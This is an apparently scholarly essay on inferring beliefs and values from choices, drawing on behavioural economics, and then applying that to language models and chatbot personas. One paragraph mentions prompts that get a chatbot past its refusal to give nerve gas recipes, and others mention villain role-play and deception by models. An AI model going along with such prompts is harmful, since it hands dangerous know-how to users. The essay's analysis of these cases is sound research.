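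None of this settles whether Ann misjudged how likely C was to pay or simply picked the wrong contract. The interpreter could find out by offering her a choice between contract C, with its lists still mixed up, and four of the ten tickets in a draw for £10. If Ann takes the four tickets over C, but takes a plain bet on rain over five tickets, then her credence that C will pay is below 0.4 while her credence in rain is above 0.5, so she misjudged how likely C was to pay. But this test works only if she makes no mistakes in choosing between bets and tickets.

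## Choosing which choices to trust and extending from them

The interpreter can use the ticket test only if she trusts Ann's choices between bets and tickets. She can't justify that trust by saying that those choices match what Ann wants, because she is using them to find out what Ann wants. The same circularity can arise in any attempt to identify a reliable domain, meaning the situations in which an interpreter takes an agent's choices to reflect its beliefs and values. An interpreter could defend any account of Ann by discarding the choices that conflict with it, so her reasons for distrusting a choice can't rely on claims about what Ann wants.

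### Independent signs of error

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose distrusting a choice if the person was wrong about what the options were. She may have attended to only a few of them, forgotten a relevant fact, misjudged the consequences or learned too slowly from experience. In one of their examples, a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. Even without knowing what x and y are, we can say that we should go by his choice of x if the room was dark or the man is blind.

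The interpreter can look for similar evidence by asking Ann whether contract C would pay on a wet day whatever else happened. If Ann doesn't know, she did not understand what she was turning down. The interpreter can also time how long Ann spent on the page. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who are injured because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, and anyone watching can see which way they look. Feedback matters too, because someone who has seen many bets of one kind pay out has had more chance to correct her misunderstandings than someone reading her first contract.

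Another sign is the difficulty of the problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Almost everyone would fail to say "181 and 457", but nobody would conclude from this that they did not want the money.

No list of such signs is complete. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out that an interpreter who corrects for every bias psychologists know of may still miss an important one, and will then draw the wrong conclusions about what people value.

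A choice that changes with irrelevant framing is also suspicious, but this sign is harder to use. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students said, for a range of sums, whether they would rather have a coffee mug or the money. Others were given the mug first and said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being given the mug first is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from the difference alone whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

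The interpreter also has to decide which features count as framing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The order in which a salesman showed Ann the cars matters only to the person choosing, so it belongs to the framing. Bernheim and Rangel call such features ancillary conditions, and they accept that different analysts will draw the line in different places. Some line is necessary, because if every feature belonged to the option, no two choices would be about the same thing. The muddled lists in Ann's contracts are an ancillary condition by this test, since they don't affect what she receives once she has signed.

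Bernheim and Rangel also consider some shortcuts. An interpreter could keep only the choices that form a consistent pattern, but any single choice is consistent by itself, and it is unclear how large a pattern has to be. She could instead go by what Ann usually does, but if Ann signs fifty confusing contracts and takes one simple bet, the bet may be the only choice Ann understood.

The interpreter could instead ask Ann which of her choices to trust. Suppose she always plans at night to go running the next morning, and in the morning always prefers to stay in bed. If the interpreter asks her at night which choice should count, the run is as far off as it was when she planned it, so her answer can hardly be neutral. The interpreter could then ask which answer to trust, but her reply would be another choice open to the same question, and so on without end.

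These shortcuts fail because they rely only on the pattern of choices to find the error. When there is little evidence about the agent's attention and understanding, Bernheim and Rangel would let the interpreter provisionally leave out a suspect choice and check whether her conclusions change when she includes it.

### Bernheim and Rangel's method

Once the interpreter has decided which situations to trust, she still needs a rule for getting from choices to a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel describe a situation by the menu of options X and the ancillary condition d, such as which option is the default. C(X, d) contains the options the person would be willing to choose in that situation, and G contains the situations the interpreter trusts. Then x ranks above y when

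for every (X, d) in G such that X contains both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

The method ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x when y is available and sometimes chooses y when x is available, the method leaves them unranked.

The ranking cannot contain a cycle, because the method assumes that Ann always chooses something and that G includes every finite menu. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, she could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would have another ranked above it.

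If Ann's choice of y from a menu is trusted, the method also never ranks anything else on that menu above y. No other method with this property ranks more pairs, because any method that ranked x above y where this one does not would do so even though Ann once chose y when x was available.

Consider three pension plans. Ann's choices are as follows:

| Plans on offer | Ann's choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A, whichever is the default |
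| A and C | A, whichever is the default |
| A, B and C | A, whichever is the default |
| B and C | B, unless C is the default, in which case C |

A ranks above B and C, because Ann never takes either when she could have A. B and C are unranked relative to each other, because she has taken each when the other was available. The interpreter can already advise Ann to take A, but if A closes to new members, the interpreter can't advise her whether to take B or C.

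Suppose the interpreter now learns that Ann doesn't open the envelope when there is a default, and can't say afterwards which plan she is in. Ann didn't compare the plans in those cases, so the interpreter has a reason to exclude them that doesn't depend on the merits of B and C. The interpreter should exclude every case with a default, including those where B was the default, because Ann was no more attentive then. In the remaining cases Ann always takes B over C, so B ranks above C.

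If the interpreter had excluded only the cases in which Ann took C, she would have been selecting the evidence to suit the answer. Interpreters are always tempted to do this, because excluding situations can add rankings of this kind but can never remove one. If Ann had in fact read both brochures carefully and treated the default as her employer's advice, the interpreter could not cite inattention as a reason to exclude cases, and B and C would stay unranked unless she found another reason.

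The method gives a similar result for the rain bets. Ann took the rain side when the offer was plain and the dry side when the lists were muddled, so the two sides are unranked while the interpreter trusts both choices. If Ann could not say when C would pay, the interpreter can exclude her choice between the contracts, and the rain side then ranks above the dry side.

Bernheim and Rangel show that trusting only choices between two options can fail, even though these choices are the easiest. Suppose Ann takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, but takes *a* when offered all three. The ranking is circular if the interpreter uses only the pairs. When the interpreter also includes the choice from all three, *a* ranks above *b* and *b* above *c*, while *a* and *c* are unranked.

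Larger menus can mislead too. In an example loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, someone takes strawberry jam when there is one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours. These choices alone do not show whether strawberry jam is better for that person than nothing. An interpreter with separate evidence that thirty flavours overwhelm people could exclude the choice from the larger menu.

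Bernheim and Rangel want a guide for policy that respects choices as such, and they don't claim to discover what people value. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents it as an advantage that their method needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. An interpreter who wants to know what Ann values has to add such an assumption, namely that she values what she consistently chooses in the trusted situations. Without it, the separability problem remains, because her choices would also fit a reading on which she always picks what she likes least.

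### Preference reversals

Sometimes two simple ways of asking what someone prefers give opposite answers. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments in which 261 male undergraduates chose between bets in pairs and later put a price on each bet separately. In every pair, one bet gave a better chance of winning and the other offered a larger prize. Students who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one. The experimenters varied whether students named a buying or a selling price, and whether they played the bets for real or received an hourly wage.

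For example, suppose the P bet gives a 90% chance of £10 and the $ bet a 15% chance of £60, so that each pays £9 on average. Ann chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but she would sell the P bet for £8 and would not sell the $ bet for less than £11. She therefore prefers the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to £9 in cash, and £9 in cash to the P bet. An interpreter who trusts all three preferences can't rank the two bets and the £9 from best to worst.

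To explain the pattern, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the bet's other features. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets, so the size of the prize affects prices more than choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic added that this behaviour need not be called irrational. They later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

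The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' results as applied to economics. But the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) recount.

Later experiments had more success in reducing reversals. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people value bets in a repeated auction. By the fifth round, the usual excess of reversals in one direction had disappeared. When people priced the bets individually, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but not in the fifth, so practice alone does not seem to explain the change. Choice tasks also produced fewer reversals than pricing tasks.

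The explanation in terms of a starting point gives the interpreter some reason to trust choices over prices, because it concerns how people set prices and does not assume that either bet is really better. The auction results are harder to interpret, because the participants may have learned what the bets were worth to them or may have moved towards other people's bids.

The results also favour the ticket method over Ramsey's, which needs a sum of money that Ann finds exactly as good as a bet. If the interpreter asks Ann to name that sum, she may start from the £100 prize and not come down far enough. The ticket method avoids this problem because Ann never has to name a price.

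### Extending the ranking to harder choices

The interpreter can often settle a hard case by checking what the trusted choices imply. For example, Ann's choice of A over B implied that taking D was a mistake. That inference depends on her credence in rain not having changed and on muddling the lists making no difference to what she wants, but it doesn't require that she maximises expected utility.

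Other extensions assume more. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers break the rules of expected utility. The doctor fits cumulative prospect theory to these answers, then replaces the patient's decision weights with the actual probabilities. In the dry month, Ann found a 5% chance of £100 as good as £13. An adviser using this method would value the bet at £5 on her behalf, and so would sell it for £10, which Ann would refuse.

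Infante and colleagues question whether there is an error here. If an experimenter tells someone that an outcome has a 1% probability and then asks her how likely it is, she will say 1%. She has no false belief to correct, and may simply care about small chances more than expected utility theory allows. This seems right, so the adviser needs a separate reason to treat Ann's weights as a mistake, such as Ann's own agreement that a 5% chance of £100 is worth only £5 to her.

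The interpreter can also explain the problem to Ann and ask again. This should work well for the contracts, because if Ann switches to C once the lists are sorted, she has corrected an error of fact.

Leonard Savage's correction of his own choices is a more doubtful case. In a version of Allais's problem with smaller prizes, he had made the two choices that no utilities can fit, taking the certain $500,000 in the first case and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second. These choices broke his own theory, so he rewrote each gamble as a draw from 100 tickets:

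| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| The gamble against it | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 11% chance of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 10% chance of $2,500,000 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options in each choice, so Savage decided that they were irrelevant. He then considered only whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would not, and concluded that he had been wrong to prefer the 10% chance of the larger prize.

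Savage consulted his feelings about a third choice and let them decide between the other two. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but deny that it uncovered a preference he had held all along. Someone else might reflect just as carefully and give up a different preference. Unlike Ann, who learns what a contract pays, Savage already knew the odds and was deciding whether to apply a principle. The interpreter should therefore give less weight to a corrected judgement if it depends on which argument the person heard. The interpreter could check this by presenting the arguments in a different order and seeing whether the person reaches the same judgement.

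If neither method settles a comparison, the interpreter can leave it open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an ordinary utility function requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or finds them equally good. They suggest alternatives that can represent gaps, including utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose one person valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and at $7.12 when selling, and we had no independent reason to distrust either figure. We could say the mug is worth more to her than $3 and less than $8, without ranking it against $5.

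Being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equally good. If Ann finds two job offers equally good, an extra £10 a year should be enough to make her prefer one. If she can't rank them, perhaps because one is more interesting and the other is closer to her family, an extra £10 probably won't make her prefer either.

Stuart Armstrong has proposed working out a person's values from her partial preferences. In a partial preference, she compares possibilities in her own mental model of a situation that differ in some limited respect, while everything else stays in the background. Ann might prefer that her pension rise with prices, for example, without considering what she would give up for it. That preference does not rank whole pension plans. To derive a ranking from many such preferences, the interpreter needs rules for weighing them when they conflict and for extending them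 to situations Ann has never imagined. Armstrong holds that these rules are normative assumptions that observation cannot supply. The approach suits an agent that is reliable only in simple cases, but the interpreter has to know what comparisons Ann makes in her head, and her choices may not reveal them.

### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists assume that people always have a complete and consistent ranking of preferences, which they would act on if they made no mistakes. On this view, economists should try to reconstruct that ranking. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they adapt from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They object that it treats a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell accounts for the mistakes, but nobody has explained how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be consistent.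 Following Kahneman, they insist that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

Their main example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Thaler and Cass Sunstein would judge what is best for Joe by what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who has all of these and the same feelings as Joe. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he will still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

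If we required a fully rational agent to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. We would have no reason to think that Joe already had that preference.

A defender of purification might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective system that some psychologists distinguish from a fast, automatic one. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later, as an addition to the fast one. It may help with particular difficulties but be unable to produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

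Hausman defines a preference as a comparison that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. On this definition, preferences can't depend on irrelevant features of the context, but Hausman accepts that sound reasoning may leave some pairs of options unranked. In a later exchange, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016, *'On the Econ within'*) acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

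*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be a coherent version of her preferences, whether or not anything inside her reasons its way to them. This avoids the implausible psychology of an inner rational agent, but there may be several coherent versions. Savage, for example, could have resolved the conflict between his two preferences by giving up either one.

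Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, a customer who pays more for the same amount makes a mistake, because the prices provide an objective ranking. Ann's contracts are partly like this. Nothing objective makes C better than D, but it is an objective fact that C pays exactly when A does. The interpreter needs only this fact and Ann's choice between the plain bets to say that she made a mistake, not a complete set of hidden preferences.

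Bernheim and Rangel's method also holds up fairly well against the objection, because it ranks only those pairs on which the trusted choices agree. Infante and colleagues find that unless the method excludes some choices, it leaves too many pairs unranked to help a policymaker. That is less of a drawback for an interpreter, because an account of Joe's values should not include a preference between cake and fruit if he has none.

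Sometimes the doctor has to decide anyway, as with the unconscious patient. Infante and colleagues suggest that she could then treat the consistent model as a regularisation, adjusting the patient's answers to fit a model she can use. Economists do something similar when they assign a single home to a jobseeker who has two. The doctor may have good reason to act on the result, but she should not claim to have discovered what the patient preferred.

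### Stable, incomplete and absent values

The interpreter can attribute a stable value to an agent when the same preference appears in every situation the interpreter has no independent reason to distrust, and the agent keeps that preference after learning what it implies. Ann's preference for plan A is a good candidate, since she takes A whatever the default is. Attributing to her a preference for B over C depends on excluding the cases with a default, so the interpreter should hold that attribution less firmly and give it up if the evidence of inattention turns out to be wrong.

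Some comparisons may pass this test while others keep changing even though the agent understands the options. The interpreter should first check whether the changes depend on a feature of the situation that the agent might reasonably care about. Someone who chooses soup on cold days and salad on warm ones, for example, has a stable preference that depends on the weather. If no such feature explains the changes, it is better to conclude that the agent's ranking is incomplete.

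To conclude that an agent has no preference between two options, the interpreter needs evidence that something else explains its choices. Suppose Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit the cafeteria puts in front, even when it costs a few pence more. The position of the food then explains his choices, and attributing a preference for cake or fruit would explain nothing more. If he takes the fruit from either position once the cake costs £1 more, he presumably cares about the £1. He may also firmly prefer either food to going without, so the lack of a preference between cake and fruit does not mean that he has no values.

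Bernheim and Rangel note that most or all choices made by young children or people with dementia may be suspect. An interpreter who excludes all their choices has no evidence of what these people want, but should not conclude that they have no preferences. Bernheim and Rangel suggest filling the gap with the choices of people who are similar in other respects but whose decisions are not suspect. This is reasonable for humans, who have a great deal in common. It is harder to say which agents are similar to a language model, whose answers may change with the order and wording of a question.

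## Interpreting a language model from its behaviour

A language model answers many people at once, so an interpreter has to decide which outputs come from the same agent before she can ask whether they are consistent with each other. She doesn't have this problem when she studies Ann, because Ann has one body and one memory.

A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A chatbot writes its reply by picking one token after another from these probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict text that people have written, then usually train it further to behave in certain ways, such as answering questions helpfully.

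Suppose Ann pastes contracts C and D into a chatbot, adds that she thinks rain is 60% likely, and asks which contract to take. She gets a recommendation for C, but when she asks the same question in a new conversation, she gets one for D. Either the same agent took part in both conversations and contradicted itself, or each conversation had its own agent and the two disagree.

### Which outputs belong to the same agent

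David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a chatbot user is talking to a virtual entity that depends on the memory of one conversation. As Congdon (2025) recounts in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he reaches this view by ruling out other candidates. The trained network is only a set of numbers until a computer runs it, so it can't be what answers the user. Nor can a particular computer, because each machine handles many conversations, and the provider can move a conversation between machines without the user noticing.

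A better candidate is a virtual instance, a single running copy of the network that several machines keep going over time. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which is a real thing we can put items into even though computers around the world maintain it. Chalmers rejects this candidate too, because a provider can switch models halfway through a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. He settles on the thread, a series of runs in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before.

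Congdon argues that threads, if they exist at all, last for a single token. Some versions of GPT-5 already send individual messages to different internal models. In principle one could alternate between two models at every token, and Congdon expects that the reply would still make sense, though he has not tried it. His conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Chalmers defines a thread so that it survives a change of model as long as the new model receives the conversation so far, so a coherent reply from two alternating models would support his view. An interpreter also couldn't attribute beliefs or desires to an agent that lasted for one token, since they show up only in how several actions fit together.

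Other philosophers divide the outputs by character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) draws on evidence that a network's internal activity falls into distinct regions, each corresponding to a stable character, or persona. On its instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. If a user gradually coaxes a chatbot out of its usual persona and into one called Aura, a second mind replaces the first. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in the network that contribute to behaviour when a given persona is active. As *This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains, this view groups together stretches of different conversations with the same model.

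The choice determines what the interpreter should make of Ann's two replies:

| Subject | Outputs that count | One reply recommends C, the other D |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Everything it produces for anyone | One agent contradicts itself |
| Thread | One conversation | Two agents disagree |
| Persona in one conversation | The part of the conversation in which it is active | Two agents disagree |
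| Persona across conversations | Everything the network produces while it is active | One agent contradicts itself, if the same persona was active both times |

The thread seems the most natural thing to interpret when trying to understand a particular reply, because everything in a thread draws on the same memory. But a thread may consist of one question and one answer, which is very little evidence. The interpreter can get more by asking the same network Ann's question in 100 new conversations. If 95 replies recommend C, the recommendation of D was probably a slip. If the replies divide evenly, the interpreter can't learn much from any one of them.

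Lewis used other people in a similar way when he interpreted Karl. In this comparison, the thread is the individual and the network is something like its kind. The comparison works only if threads from one network behave alike, which the interpreter has to check.

### Quasi-beliefs

Whichever subject the interpreter chooses, someone will probably object that it doesn't really believe anything. Chalmers introduced the term quasi-belief to set this objection aside. A system has a quasi-belief that p if, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, its behaviour would count as that of something that believes p. Quasi-desires are defined the same way. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and offers no theory of belief.

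A quasi-belief may also be a belief. An interpretivist will say that every quasi-belief is one. A functionalist can agree that a chatbot has quasi-beliefs but wait for evidence about its internal states before deciding whether they are beliefs. Both can use quasi-beliefs to predict what the chatbot will do. If it quasi-believes that recommending C is the most helpful thing it could do, and quasi-desires to do the most helpful thing, they should expect it to recommend C, other things being equal.

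Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon thinks this makes the notion too weak, because ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could then quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks language models differ from ELIZA in kind, and that we will eventually have to say whether the models' beliefs are real. But Chalmers's definition requires an *appropriate* scheme of interpretation, and a demanding scheme could exclude ELIZA.

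Another objection is that a model's behaviour is too unstable to interpret. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough, and that a model may have quasi-beliefs on some subjects but not on others, where its answers are inconsistent.

### The interpretivist case

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a more demanding scheme, in which the beliefs, desires and intentions we attribute to a system must explain its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by a combination of how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of independently specifiable circumstances it covers, and how easy the predictions are to work out.

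We could easily explain an apple's fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground, but this predicts nothing new, because we can tell when the apple wants to fall only by watching it. If we say that a friend bought coffee because she wanted some, we can predict that she won't want more after several cups and may want coffee again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

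ELIZA fails this test, even if it fools someone for an hour. Treating its replies as the output of a lookup table explains them better and also predicts where it will go wrong.

If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask for facts about Lu, it might reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, we could explain this reply by the training text and the numbers in the network, but nobody could work out the reply that way. It is much easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has some general beliefs about such people.

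The example is a little too easy, because "professor" and "office hours" often occur together, and a crude theory of word association might predict the same list. A better test would add that Lu retired last year. If office hours then disappear from the list and the French stays, attributing beliefs has predicted something that the crude theory probably would not.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald's main argument concerns names. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald develop this comparison into the view that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their output comes from human writing.

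Lederman and Mahowald defend this view up to a point. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" refers to the poet even if the page blew into the copier, because the copy traces back to something a person wrote. A program that replaces the name might print "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written that sentence, and it is false, but it still means something, because the name comes from human writing and the program keeps the structure of the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think language models could produce meaningful new sentences in a similar way, by reusing human words and reliably combining them into sentences people can understand.

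This explanation doesn't work for a name that the model has made up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training text had used the name for him. Lederman and Mahowald also expect models to be able to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it. That example is stronger because the parts didn't exist before, so nobody could have named them.

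On a standard theory, a speaker who introduces a name must intend to use it for something. If the model had that intention, there is nothing left to explain. Otherwise the intention must come from a person, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **People who gave feedback during training.** Models that never received such feedback also produce text that seems meaningful.
- **The developers.** The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures, including ones nobody has thought about. But suppose one team builds a model to be a chatbot and another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
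- **The user.** A program that generated random prompts might hit on the request for a new name by chance. The reply would seem to refer to Robespierre just the same.
- **The reader.** If a reader's understanding were enough, marks that the wind made in the sand could be a sentence about Shakespeare. A more careful version requires that the reader could learn something from the words. But a frog that croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain would be informative without speaking English.

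Each of these replies relies on a judgement about an unusual case, and some philosophers judge differently. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a version of the appeal to developers, in which names in a model's output refer because of the intentions behind its design. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but deny that models have them and conclude that the output has no meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the compromise view that most of a model's output is meaningful but its invented names are not.

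The argument is therefore only as strong as our confidence that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre and that no human intention explains why it does. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the argument provides some evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions. If they are right, it also suggests that the thread has the intention, because the name refers to Robespierre only in that conversation, and the same network might use it for someone else in the next.

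### What a chatbot might want

Most of what we want to know about an agent's desires is more general than whether it intends to use a name, and the evidence for these general desires seems weaker. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether models converse for reasons, as we do when we ask a question because we want to know the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as directed at goals, and find the data "not decisive".

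The most obvious desire to attribute to a chatbot is the desire to be helpful. But it might instead want to continue the text in the most likely way, or to play whatever character the conversation calls for. In ordinary conversations, all three desires lead to the same reply. For example, a chatbot that wants to continue the text in the most likely way, and believes that a helpful assistant is speaking, will write the same thing as one that wants to help. This is another instance of the separability problem, because a difference in belief makes up for a difference in desire.

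The interpreter can look for cases in which the candidates come apart:

| What the chatbot receives | Wants to help | Wants to continue the text | Wants to play its character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two contracts and Ann's question | Recommends C | Recommends C | Recommends C |
| A transcript of a careless assistant's mistakes, then Ann's question | Recommends C | Makes another careless mistake | Makes another careless mistake |
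| Part of a bus timetable, with no question | Asks what Ann needs | Adds more bus times | Asks what Ann needs, if the character is an assistant |

These predictions depend on further assumptions. For example, a chatbot that wants to help might think it is being asked to imitate the transcript, so the interpreter should also try cases in which Ann says clearly that she needs the right answer.

Attributing to a model the desire to continue the text in the most likely way also requires a definition of "most likely". If it means most likely in human writing, the attribution will often be wrong, because further training can make a model's output differ from human writing. If it means most likely by the network's own probabilities, the attribution fits whatever the network tends to produce, so it is no more informative than the interpretation that Ann wants to do exactly what she does.

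*Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, considers whether a chatbot has a desire to play a character. A chatbot normally refuses to give out recipes for nerve gas, but some prompts get round the refusal. Perhaps such a prompt makes it play a different character, so that its apparent preferences change while its drive to play a character persists. The page treats this as closer to the truth than the alternative, but doubts that models of mid-2025 had preferences in the full sense. It considers it more likely that a "context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" drove them. If so, each candidate desire would predict some of the chatbot's replies and fail on others, and an interpreter would find no simple rule for when each one applies.

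The candidate desires may also belong to different subjects. A desire to continue text would belong to the network, if it belongs to anything, while a desire to help could belong to the assistant in one conversation. An interpreter who hasn't settled which subject she is describing may mistake the desires of different subjects for conflicting desires in one.

### The role-play reading

Some philosophers and researchers think that a chatbot's apparent beliefs and desires belong only to a character, as Hamlet's do. In an example from Anthropic, a model completes a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To do this, the model needs some way of keeping track of what Linda and David each believe and want. We wouldn't attribute David's ambition to the model, and on this role-play reading, we shouldn't attribute the helpful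 assistant's wishes to it either. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats our conversations with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

Congdon's version of the objection is that a prompt to act as a villain can instantly invert a model's quasi-beliefs. He thinks a state this easy to reverse is a prediction made for one context and hardly deserves to be called psychological. He allows that some preferences persist across contexts, such as the support for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models, but thinks there are few of them.

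Whether the beliefs are really inverted depends on what the villain does. Suppose Ann's chatbot, told to play a crooked salesman, recommends the worse contract, D, in every conversation, however the lists are arranged, and gives plausible but false reasons. It could hardly pick D this reliably without information about which contract is better, so the best explanation is that it still believes C is better and is now acting on a different desire. If it picked C and D about equally often, the interpreter would have no reason to attribute that belief and desire to it.

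In a Substack discussion with pauldfr, a commenter called Simon gives a different reply. Simon suspects that people talk of role-play because they are mistakenly looking for one set of beliefs and desires that belongs to the whole model. Since different conversations involve different personas, Simon thinks we should attribute beliefs and desires to agents that each exist for roughly one conversation. The villain and the assistant are then no more puzzling than two people who disagree. But what the interpreter learns about one of these agents may not help her predict the next.

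Dung and Thormann (2026), who focus on deception by language models, find that researchers also use the vocabulary of role-play in different and possibly contradictory ways. One researcher might mean that an underlying agent is pretending, while another might mean that there is no agent at all. These lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model has desires. An actor who plays a villain wants something, such as to give a good performance, and knows things that the villain doesn't. Someone who compares a chatbot to an actor is therefore attributing some beliefs and desires to it.

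### When odd output is a mistake

Language models do impressive work but also fail in ways that seem irrational. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare this to a puzzle for social scientists, who have to decide how to understand strange behaviour in other cultures and whether to call it irrational. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed in response, which they think can help us decide when a model's behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

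We explain people's behaviour in more than one way. Lederman and Mahowald point out that explanations based on beliefs and desires don't cover shivering, and get slips of the tongue and invented memories wrong. We explain these biologically and still say that people have beliefs. Similarly, a model may get a logic problem right only because it learned an accidental pattern in its training text. We can explain that answer by the training text and still attribute beliefs to the model, as long as those beliefs explain enough of its other behaviour.

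False statements need not show that a model lacks beliefs either. Suppose the model falsely says that Lu teaches at Harvard, though nobody told it so. If it also says that Lu's office is in Cambridge, we can predict its replies by assuming it believes that Lu teaches at Harvard. But if it then places Lu in Paris and Tokyo, at some point a belief about where Lu works no longer explains its replies. On the interpretivist view, a model this inconsistent about every subject would have no beliefs at all.

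The interpreter can classify the chatbot's recommendation of D in the same way. If the chatbot recommends C whenever the lists are sorted and D whenever they are muddled, and can't identify when the muddled version of C would pay, it has made the same mistake as Ann. The interpreter can then treat it as an agent that misjudged how likely C was to pay. If it instead recommends whichever contract comes first on the page, even after Ann has sorted the lists, the order explains the recommendation, and attributing a belief about the contracts would add nothing to the explanation.

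Intermediate cases are harder. The interpreter still needs what Thagard and Nisbett demand, an account of how the agent goes wrong, but she can't take it from human psychology. She has to test the model to find out which inferences it makes easily. If it can solve a difficult equation, she shouldn't assume that it can also do something people find easier.

She also shouldn't attribute a reply to a quirk of the training text only because the reply conflicts with her account, just as she couldn't discard Ann's choices for that reason. Before looking at new replies, she should say which circumstances she expects to produce non-rational behaviour, such as a change in the order of the contracts.

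### Whether interpretivism attributes minds too freely

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that a coherent story about a system's beliefs may have nothing to do with what goes on inside it. We could say that the chess computer Deep Blue was pondering its moves when it was only processing data about positions. People evolved to work out what is going on in other people's minds, whose brains are like their own, and DeVita thinks people mistakenly apply this ability to chatbots. He cites evidence that people see more agency in ChatGPT after seeing as few as three examples of its output.

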